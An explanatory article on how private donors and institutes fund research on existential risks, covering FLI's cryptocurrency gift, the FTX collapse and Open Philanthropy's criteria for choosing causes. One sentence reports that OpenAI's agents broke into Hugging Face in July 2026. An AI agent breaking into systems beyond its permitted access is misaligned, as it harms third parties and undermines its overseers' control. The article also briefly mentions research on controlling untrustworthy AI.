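# How private institutes fund and convene research on existential risks from nanotechnology, AI and biotechnology

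## What existential risk institutes do and how they began

Existential risk institutes are organisations concerned with events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Some employ researchers, while others make grants, hold conferences or advise wealthy donors. Most are small nonprofits, and a few are university centres. A handful of donors with fortunes from technology companies fund a large share of the work. The field grew up around three technologies: molecular manufacturing (a proposed way to build products using machines that place molecules with atomic precision, also called molecular nanotechnology), advanced artificial intelligence, and biotechnology that could produce engineered pathogens.

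### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. A risk is existential if it is global and terminal, so that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom treated probability separately and based it on people's best judgment at the time, so he counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some physicists then feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, although we now know that it could not.

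Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the grid so that scope also extended across generations. An existential risk now had to threaten crushing harm to all or almost all future generations. Such harm could occur if humanity went extinct, stagnated permanently below the level of technology it could have reached, reached that level in an irremediably flawed form, or reached it in good form but later ruined everything. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. For example, a stable world regime that permanently blocked further technological change would qualify.

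A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 book on the subject, set the threshold at roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of the book. A pandemic that killed fifty million people but did not destroy civilisation would pass that threshold without being an existential catastrophe. The US Congress later wrote both terms into law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), and limited "existential" to human extinction. Under those definitions, Bostrom's world of permanent stagnation would be a global catastrophe at most.

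The distinction matters to donors because of the number of future lives at stake. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century. Then some 10<sup>16</sup> lives lie ahead, and lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind. This conclusion holds only if value adds up across lives and does not depend on when people live. Donors would also need a way to tell a grant that lowers the probability by 10<sup>-8</sup> from one that does nothing, and the calculation does not provide one.

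Some scholars reject the ranking itself. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the bar "unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. Bostrom had warned that an endurable risk may still be a horror, but in the same paper he called the world wars and the great plagues "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. A funder who takes that standpoint will give less priority to preventing disasters of that kind.

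### Why these three technologies

In 2002, Bostrom listed ways humanity could suddenly go extinct and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war. He worried about a bacterium-sized machine that could consume the biosphere by feeding on organic matter and copying itself. He thought such a machine would be easier to build than any defence against it. It would also be hard to regulate, because its makers would need neither rare isotopes nor a large factory.

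Bostrom gave advanced AI one short paragraph. He wrote that the designers of a superintelligent system might give it the wrong goal by mistake, and that the system might have the power to achieve it. In his example, people ask the system to solve a mathematical problem, and without any malice it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom pointed to a recent case of an engineered pathogen. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had created a strain of mousepox that killed every unprotected animal and half of the vaccinated ones, and they published the work openly. Bostrom thought that a tyrant or terrorist might one day design a human virus that combined long latency with high mortality, and he doubted that anyone could contain the knowledge needed to make one.

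The origin of Bostrom's list is relevant to its order. He presented an early version in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation set up to promote nanotechnology and prepare for it. In a note on Foresight's site, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wondered whether the text might become a Foresight white paper. He cited Foresight's guidelines and background papers on the dangers of nanotechnology, along with a paper from one of its conferences. Foresight had thus supplied an early audience and a good part of the literature for a list that put nanotechnology at the top. This does not make the reasoning wrong, and Bostrom offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

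### The Oxford survey of 2008

The numbers that people most often attach to these risks in the early literature come from one meeting. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, held a conference on global catastrophic risks from 17 to 20 July 2008, and the organisers passed round an informal questionnaire. It asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the medians:

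| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Asked separately about extinction from any cause, the respondents gave a median of 19%.

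Respondents thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but that an engineered pandemic was forty times as likely to cause extinction. For AI, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction were the same, as if the typical respondent expected any AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone.

The survey is very weak evidence about the world. Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people answered or what share of those present did. The participants had chosen to spend four days discussing catastrophe. The Future of Humanity Institute's programme (2008) lists speakers including the law professor Jonathan Wiener, the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, so most participants can have had no special knowledge of most of the risks in the survey. Sandberg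 and Bostrom left blank answers out of the medians, although they admitted that some blanks may have meant zero; if so, the true medians are lower. They also warned of the availability heuristic (people overrate whatever comes easily to mind) and advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt.

Despite the caution, Bostrom cited the poll in 2013. He wrote that estimates of 10 to 20% for the century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question. In the footnote citing the poll, he added that its respondents, mainly academic experts, need not represent the wider expert community. The 19% figure is evidence of little more than opinion at one meeting in Oxford.

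### Research, grants, convening and advice

The organisations in this field do four jobs, and many do more than one. Research organisations employ people to produce analysis or experiments. Grantmakers fund other people's work, from their own money or on a donor's behalf. Conveners bring chosen people together in conferences, workshops, exercises or fellowships to start or steer work. Donor advisers compare causes and applicants, then recommend where donors should give.

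| Organisation | Main job | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford (closed 2024) | Research | Conferences |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Research | Workshops and conferences |
| Foresight Institute | Convening | Grants, prizes, fellowships |
| Future of Life Institute | Grants and convening, chiefly on AI | Campaigns for regulation |
| Biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Washington | Convening, including simulated outbreaks for officials | Research and policy proposals |
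| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | Grants | Advice to donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Advice to donors | Small grants through volunteers with budgets |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advice to donors | Grants from pooled funds |

The names of these institutes are a poor guide to what they do. The Foresight Institute calls itself a research organisation, but its website lists conferences, workshops, seminars, grants, prizes, a fellowship and two hubs with office space and computing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises applications and their evaluation, while donors make the gifts. Its notice *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* calls it a "virtual fund". The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports that twelve evaluators advised a single donor, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

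Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in the field. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Since taking its current name, it has offered free advice to anyone who wants to give on a large scale, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. It has also paid some of the early running costs of Longview, which advises other donors.

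The institutes also share people, so counting institutes overstates the number of independent judgements. *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a policy brief by Beckstead, Bostrom and colleagues, came from a group drawn from the Oxford and Cambridge centres and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. The Global Challenges Foundation, a private Swedish body, published *12 Risks with infinite impact* by Dennis Pamlin, its project manager, and Stuart Armstrong, a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute. Pamlin and Armstrong credited Seth Baum, who had reviewed the Oxford book and by then ran his own institute.

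### Legal forms and public records

A US nonprofit has no owners. It may take in more than it spends, but it must use the surplus for its stated purpose. Charity Navigator's *The Foresight Institute* lists Foresight as a 501(c)(3) organisation, a term that comes from the section of the tax code covering charities. Such organisations generally pay no federal tax on their charitable income, and their US donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income.

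A donor-advised fund is an account at a US charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction immediately and later recommends where the money should go. The charity legally owns the money once it is paid in, but usually follows the donor's recommendation. No general federal rule sets a deadline for paying out the money.

Most of what outsiders know about a US nonprofit's finances comes from its Form 990, a public annual return that lists its income, spending, grants and board members. The public copy for an ordinary charity normally omits donors' names, and the return of a charity that hosts donor-advised funds does not show who recommended each grant. Because the Cambridge centre is part of a British university, it files no Form 990 of its own.

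### Dates, 1986 to 2026

Foresight opened in 1986 and held its first nanotechnology conference in 1989. The broadcaster Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded NTI in 2001, and Bostrom's paper on existential risks followed in 2002. The Future of Humanity Institute started work in 2005, the Cambridge centre in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety the same year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019. Congress passed a law on global catastrophic risk in December 2022. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

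### Why private donors came first

A common explanation for this history is that governments funded the technologies and left work on extreme risks to private donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) makes a related argument in the announcement of its new name. Companies at the frontier of AI and biotechnology get the rewards immediately, it argues, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne by others, and even a large country captures only a small part of the worldwide benefit of the research it funds. On this view, safety work would be underfunded unless philanthropists stepped in.

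There is decent evidence of the shortage. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks, and thought that a million dollars would make a vast difference. In 2009 Baum named AI and nanotechnology as the risks that lacked strong institutional support for research. Bostrom and Baum worked in the field and Coefficient Giving was inviting donors to use its services, so all three had an interest in reporting a shortage. But nobody has identified a large public programme on AI or nanotechnology risk from those years.

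The explanation fits biology badly, because governments were already paying for vaccines, disease surveillance and defence against biological weapons. Bostrom cited a forecast by the National Intelligence Council, a US government body, in his passage on a doomsday virus. After the attacks of September 2001, he added that American defence priorities had moved in the direction he wanted. Private funders could still find gaps in government work, particularly on the most extreme risks.

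The claim that governments fund a technology but leave aside its extreme risks does not fit nanotechnology well. After 2000, US federal money went largely to materials science and nanoscale devices, and the government was not funding molecular manufacturing. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in 2003 that the assemblers Foresight had in mind were physically impossible, so an official who believed him would have seen no extreme risk to leave aside. Bostrom gave other reasons for the neglect, which apply to universities as much as to ministries: the technologies were new, the subject was speculative and crossed many disciplines, and people dislike thinking about it.

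Congress eventually passed a law in 2022 that requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and report to Congress every ten years. In *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, the Federation of American Scientists had welcomed an earlier bill because pandemics and climate change had caught the government "flat-footed", a criticism that the government was slow more than that it was absent. The department has since published its first assessment, which Pielke describes in *Global Existential Risks*. Private donors did act before the government on molecular manufacturing and organised AI safety work, but for nanotechnology at least, the government was absent because of disbelief as well as neglect.

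## Where the money comes from and how it is held

Money for research on existential risk usually passes through several organisations before a researcher spends it. A donor moves shares, cash or cryptocurrency into a holding vehicle, a legal body that keeps the money until someone decides how to use it. The most common are private foundations and donor-advised funds. A grantmaker then picks a recipient, often an institute, which pays researchers directly or through their universities. The money can go unspent for years, gain or lose value, or go to an organisation the donor never had in mind.

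### The usual route

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs. Late in 2025, Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures, the couple's private foundation, at about $10 billion, with more in donor-advised funds. They give mostly through the foundation and those funds, and Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the grants. A "Coefficient grant" may therefore legally be a gift from Good Ventures or from the charity that hosts a donor-advised fund.

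How firmly the money is committed depends on how it is held. US law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year, and its founders cannot take the principal back. Donors to a donor-advised fund cannot take their money back either, but the fund has no yearly minimum. Moskovitz and Tuna can change their minds about the $11 billion until they transfer it, and its size moves with the stock market. They want to give away the vast majority of their fortune, and had given more than $4 billion by late 2025, including over $600 million in that fiscal year.

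Other donors have begun to give through Coefficient too. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient had directed more than $200 million from other people in 2025. The two funds that Forbes India names as beneficiaries work on lead poisoning and economic growth, so these donors have probably broadened support for AI safety less than the total suggests.

### Vitalik Buterin's gift of 2021

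The Future of Life Institute (FLI) got most of its money from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum network. The makers of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu had sent him a huge quantity of their tokens without asking him, and he gave some of them to FLI. The gift had a stated value of $665.8 million. FLI had never before received more than $3.3 million in a year, even though Elon Musk had paid for its first grants programme.

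The table shows what happened next. The figures up to 2024 come from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page of data from the institute's Forms 990, and the 2025 figures come from the institute's audited *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Contributions received | Expenses, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5m | $0.5m | $2.4m |
| 2021 | $670.5m | $16.1m | $537.1m |
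| 2022 | $0.02m | $379.0m | $11.6m |
| 2023 | $4.9m | $16.3m | $1.2m |
| 2024 | $21.1m | $17.4m | $5.1m |
| 2025 | $45.2m | $46.2m | $4.3m |

The stated value was the number of tokens multiplied by their market price, but nobody could have sold so many at that price, because there were few buyers and each large sale pushed the price down. FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021. If all of that came from the tokens, the sale raised about $542 million. Buterin's own figure is roughly $500 million. He had expected FLI to get only $10 million to $25 million because the market was so thin, according to *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, a report by the news site The Block.

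Almost all of this money left the books of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) within a year. Its financial statement shows $372.7 million in grants and $150.8 million in investment losses for 2022. The losses alone equaled more than a quarter of FLI's net assets at the start of the year. FLI's Form 990 for 2022 shows a smaller loss, $90.0 million, because the form's revenue section leaves out falls in the value of unsold assets.

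Half of the grant money went to two new charities that FLI had set up. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a commercial compilation of grants from tax returns, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation, which mainly makes grants, and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. (The Lightcone Foundation is separate from Lightcone Commons, a grants platform that appears below.) Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but the recipients' returns indicate that they were made in 2022. For that year, Siviq reports that the Lightcone Foundation had $163.3 million in revenue and $147.7 million in year-end assets, and Cause IQ reports that the Future of Life Foundation received $25,025,000 in contributions. Kindora's list omits most of the other $185 million or so that FLI granted in 2022.

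The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and as serving "in part" as an endowment. Strictly, an endowment is money that a donor gives on condition that the recipient preserves the principal and spends only the returns. Buterin set no conditions, and the 2025 accounts show no restricted funds, so FLI chose to treat part of the gift as an endowment, and its board could reverse that choice.

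The endowment seems to sit mainly in the Lightcone Foundation. FLI reported that individuals and new donors gave it only $85,000 in 2024 and that the endowment covered the shortfall, but its tax return shows $21.1 million in contributions. The difference is almost exactly $21.05 million, the size of one grant to FLI in Kindora's list of the Lightcone Foundation's grants. In 2025 the foundation gave FLI another $45.2 million, while all other donors combined gave about $37,000. Most of FLI's money comes from one gift made in 2021, which is not apparent from its returns alone because they show around $6 million in assets and tens of millions in contributions. FLI is using up that gift quickly, as the 2025 payment equals about 31% of what the foundation held at the end of 2022.

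Buterin has since objected to some of the spending, complaining that FLI had turned from the technical programme he expected towards cultural and political action. He also worried about political campaigns with so much money behind them. FLI replies on its website that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. An unconditional gift like his keeps an institute independent of its donor, but leaves the donor no remedy if the institute changes course.

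The last stage, from institute to researcher, began in 2021, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced a $25 million grant programme, paid in dollars over several years. "Shiba Inu Grants" would support projects, and "Vitalik Buterin Fellowships" would support people, including computer scientists with new doctorates, who would get three years of funding at an institution of their choice. FLI normally paid universities and other nonprofits, which then paid the researchers. Some grants passed through another organisation. Kindora's list includes $365,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, for its collaboration with a university centre on AI, and $247,000 to the Foresight Institute for a course on imagining future worlds. Money from the Shiba Inu cryptocurrency has therefore also reached the oldest of the nanotechnology institutes.

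### Who funds AI safety

The fullest public list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a platform for small public grants, last updated on 1 November. Many of its numbers are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Its stake in OpenAI |
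| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Several donors |
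| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Coefficient Giving and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | $10m | Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Users of its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | Donations |
| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

Coefficient Giving's share of total spending falls from about 72% (409/566) in 2025 to about 54% (1,000/1,852) in 2026. On these figures, the field is becoming less dependent on one funder while total spending more than triples.

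The fall is less certain than it looks, because the figures for both years include money for risks other than AI. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. If half of it went to AI, the share would drop to 37%. The 2025 figure is less affected, but it includes $85 million from a fund for several global catastrophic risks, and without that the share is 67%. The figures also undercount AI funding, because Coefficient's public database omits some large grants. These include $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

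The forecasts for the other funders are also uncertain. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%.

Some money appears twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, which trains people for work in AI safety and also makes its own grants. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into the first round at Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks such overlaps do not change the broad picture. This is true of Coefficient's share, since removing BlueDot's whole row raises Coefficient's 2026 share by about a third of a percentage point.

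Counting by organisation understates how concentrated the funding is by donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directed $35 million in 2025 and expects to reach $64 million in 2026, but the increase comes largely from Moskovitz, who is providing $29.0 million of the 2026 main round. Tallinn is providing the other $34.1 million, close to the previous year's total. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone Commons' first round. The new rows in the table therefore partly show one donor using several channels, rather than new independent sources of money. Having several channels may still be useful, because different people judge the applications in each.

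Manifund leaves FLI out of the table. FLI's website lists eight grants for 2025 worth $7.1 million, while its audited accounts show $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations. The larger figure would place FLI just below Macroscopic for 2025, though it may not all have gone to AI safety. FLI has paused its doctoral fellowships for new applicants in autumn 2026.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

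Relying on a few donors has already gone wrong once. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most good per dollar, as still dealing with the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022, FTX's charitable arm opened the FTX Future Fund, led by Nick Beckstead, to support work on AI, biosecurity and other matters affecting humanity's long-term future. The fund aimed to spend at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion.

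By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, some through regranting, in which chosen individuals get a budget and make grants on their own judgement. By September it had committed about $160 million. In early November customers rushed to withdraw deposits that FTX did not have. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

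Grantees that were still waiting for money from FTX and its foundation lost it. US bankruptcy law also lets administrators reclaim payments made in the two years before a filing if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got too little in return. A charitable grant gives the company nothing that its creditors can use, so an innocent charity may have to return money it has already spent. Effective Ventures, the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. FTX's administrators also went to court for records of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco.

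The shock also affected organisations that the Future Fund had not supported. Open Philanthropy invited applications from projects that had lost Future Fund money, but it paused most new commitments in its long-term programmes while it reconsidered how high to set its standards for grants. Technology shares had fallen sharply that year, so the field's biggest remaining donor was poorer at a time when more organisations needed his support.

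FTX had also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic, the AI company. The administrators sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went to FTX's creditors.

### How much depends on AI companies

Much of the money the field now expects would come from the same kind of shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example is Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still funds it.

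The claim is too strong for the money that already exists. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and then at the software company Asana. He invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025, which is about 2% of the couple's personal and foundation wealth. Even if the stake had since quadrupled, it would be less than a tenth of the total. The couple moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early in 2025, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They own no part of OpenAI, because the $30 million Good Ventures gave it in 2017 was a gift to a nonprofit. Their indirect exposure to AI is harder to measure, but Facebook's parent, Meta, is spending heavily on AI, so a general fall in AI shares would hurt Moskovitz too.

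Tallinn is more exposed. He led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and invested early in DeepMind, the laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He has also held a good deal of cryptocurrency, and for several years up to 2024 he tied his minimum annual giving to the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. His giving can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

Coefficient has started to invest in AI and biosecurity companies as well as making grants. According to Manifund, it announced in October 2026 that the resulting shares would by default go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, rather than to Coefficient or Good Ventures. Coefficient wants to avoid having a stake in companies that would be affected by the AI policy work it funds. Any gains from the shares would pay for work on malaria and would not add to the budget for AI safety.

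The OpenAI Foundation depends on one company's value more than any other funder in the table does. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit owned about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Its three main programmes are curing diseases, support for civil society, and "AI resilience". The AI resilience programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants and planned to invest over $1 billion across its programmes within a year.

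The foundation has been slower to pay out money than to announce it. By late September it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, Inside Philanthropy reported, and it counts signed agreements rather than payments towards the $1 billion. On 1 November it still had not published a list of its AI resilience grants, so outsiders could not see which safety work it had paid for. It also had no way for AI safety researchers to apply, and it had publicly named only three people on the team. It could become the second-largest funder in the field, or the largest if it chose.

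Anthropic's owners and staff are the other expected source. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which Anthropic had promised to match. Shares in a private company are hard to sell because there are few buyers and the company controls sales. A stock market listing makes them much easier to sell, usually after a period when insiders may not do so. In early September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still planning to list.

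Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies listed. This would equal about 6.5% of all US charitable giving in 2025, which Fortune (2026) gives as $617.2 billion. Berger's organisation wants to advise these new donors, and Stan notes that his figure is a projection her publication could not check. Fortune also cites a Forbes estimate that roughly $300 billion of new wealth could go into philanthropy over several years.

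The money could reach charities more slowly than Berger expects. If the whole $300 billion went into private foundations that paid out the legal minimum of about 5%, charities would receive $15 billion a year. To reach $40 billion, the foundations would have to pay out more than 13%. Geneva Global, a consultancy for donors, predicts in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* that payout rates will end up "closer to the floor than the ceiling", because it expects newly rich people in AI to behave much as earlier rich people did. Past practice supports that view, although Moskovitz and Tuna have become richer while trying to give quickly.

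Not all of this money will go to existential risk. One of the first campaigns aimed at AI workers raised $2.3 million for farm animals, and another $200,000 in repeat donations. Its organisers held dinners at companies including OpenAI to talk about factory farming. These sums are tiny compared with the forecasts, but they show that charities outside AI safety are already competing for these donors.

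In *What should we do about all this AI money?* (July 2026), the magazine Asterisk asked Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich whether the field has enough talented people to absorb a large increase in funding. There seem to be enough for small grants. When grantmaking.ai, an offshoot of Manifund, offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the money covered 33. This is weak evidence that the field could absorb grants of $100 million, which need large organisations that can manage them.

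### What a crash would do

Institutes are expanding, and they would still owe salaries and rent if AI shares crashed. BlueDot went from 6 to 20 employees in six months, plans to reach about 50 within a year, and is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. An institute can lose heavily even after moving a volatile gift into other investments, as FLI did in 2022, when it lost over a quarter of its assets.

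Donors have already handed over much of the money, so a fall in AI shares might not cut funding soon. Good Ventures' $10 billion could sustain Coefficient's total giving at the 2025 level, a little over $1 billion a year, for most of a decade, provided that the foundation's investments held their value. A fall in shares might also reduce the need for safety research if investors sold because AI had stopped improving. But if shares fell because companies had borrowed too much or interest rates had risen, AI systems could keep getting more capable, and safety research would lose funding while it was needed as much as before.

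Newer donors offer limited protection. In September 2026, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund, to be spent over three to seven years. The money comes from outside the American circle of donors, but a technology investor's wealth is likely to suffer in the same crash. Astralis, which has British and Swedish arms, pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy.

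Astralis's rule limits AI companies' influence over its grants. It does less to reduce the fund's exposure to technology valuations, since donors who work outside AI companies can still own technology shares. Astralis and GTR together account for about 6% of the money expected in 2026, so if Moskovitz and Tuna had to halve their giving, these two funds could replace only a fraction of the lost money.

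## How funders decide which technologies to support

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of the money in this field, so the way their advisers at Open Philanthropy compare causes has strongly influenced which technologies get attention. The advisers developed their approach between about 2014 and 2016. They judged pandemics, AI, asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear weapons and nanotechnology, among other risks, by the same three criteria. Biosecurity and AI became large programmes, but nanotechnology did not.

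### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy defined importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. A problem is neglected if it gets little attention from others, particularly other large donors. (In 2014 the staff spoke of "crowdedness", the opposite of neglectedness.) A problem is tractable if a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress. Coefficient Giving now describes these criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness.

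The connection with cost-effectiveness becomes clear if one turns the criteria into three factors and multiplies them:

- importance: the good done by solving 1% of the problem
- tractability: the percentage of the problem solved by 1% more resources
- neglectedness: the percentage that an extra dollar adds to existing resources

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening this century and would kill 100 million people. Preventing it would save one million lives in expectation. Suppose also that the world spends $10 million on prevention, and that spending 1% more would solve 0.05% of the problem. That extra $100,000 would save 500 lives in expectation, at $200 each. If the world already spent $1 billion, a 1% increase would cost $10 million and save the same 500 lives, at $20,000 each.

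Funders can look up only one of these numbers, existing spending, and its size depends on whose money they count. Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, put US government spending on biosecurity at about $5 billion in 2012, but he knew of only one American foundation active in the area. A donor who counts government money will estimate the benefit of a further dollar to be hundreds of times smaller than a donor who counts only foundation money will. Berger thought the distinction could matter because private money might influence how governments spend much larger sums.

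The other numbers are guesses. If the chance of the disaster is 0.01% instead of 1%, the cost of saving a life rises from $200 to $20,000. Errors also multiply, so an assessor who is ten times too optimistic about each of three factors will overstate the good done 1,000-fold. The 0.05% is probably the weakest figure, since nobody can observe how much of a catastrophe a grant prevented. It may even be negative if the spending brings a dangerous technology closer. In that case neglectedness makes matters worse, because each dollar does more harm in a field with little other funding.

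For catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy's staff mostly used the three criteria to organise their judgement, without multiplying figures. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes a later version of the method. Staff compare the next funding opportunities in different causes, aiming for a portfolio in which these offer similar expected benefits. They also use the criteria to look for outliers, such as lead poisoning, which does widespread harm and gets little funding.

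### The shortlist of 2014

Berger thought catastrophic risks as a group did well on importance and crowdedness but badly on tractability. Humanity has little experience of such events, and a donor would struggle to know whether a grant had reduced the danger. He tentatively concluded that the strengths outweighed the weakness.

Berger ranked natural risks low, partly because of a short calculation. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed would have been 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%, so the natural risk is probably lower. Berger acknowledged that this reasoning is flawed because only survivors can do the calculation. But evidence on particular hazards also suggested that the risk was low. NASA had tracked 93% of the asteroids large enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe, which left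 a roughly 1 in 100,000 chance of such an impact over the next century. Humanity's long survival is not similar evidence of safety for technologies that are only decades old.

Nuclear weapons and climate change were dangerous enough to qualify, but donors already gave tens of millions of dollars a year to reduce nuclear risk and hundreds of millions to address climate change. Berger's leading candidates were biosecurity, research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight), and possibly AI. He still hoped to commission a brief look at nanotechnology.

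### The investigation of molecular manufacturing

Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) was a "shallow investigation", meant to help decide whether the subject, also called molecular manufacturing, deserved more research. Nick Beckstead, who later led the FTX Future Fund, carried it out. He asked whether the technology was possible, when it might arrive, what harm it could do, what a donor could do about it and who was already working on it.

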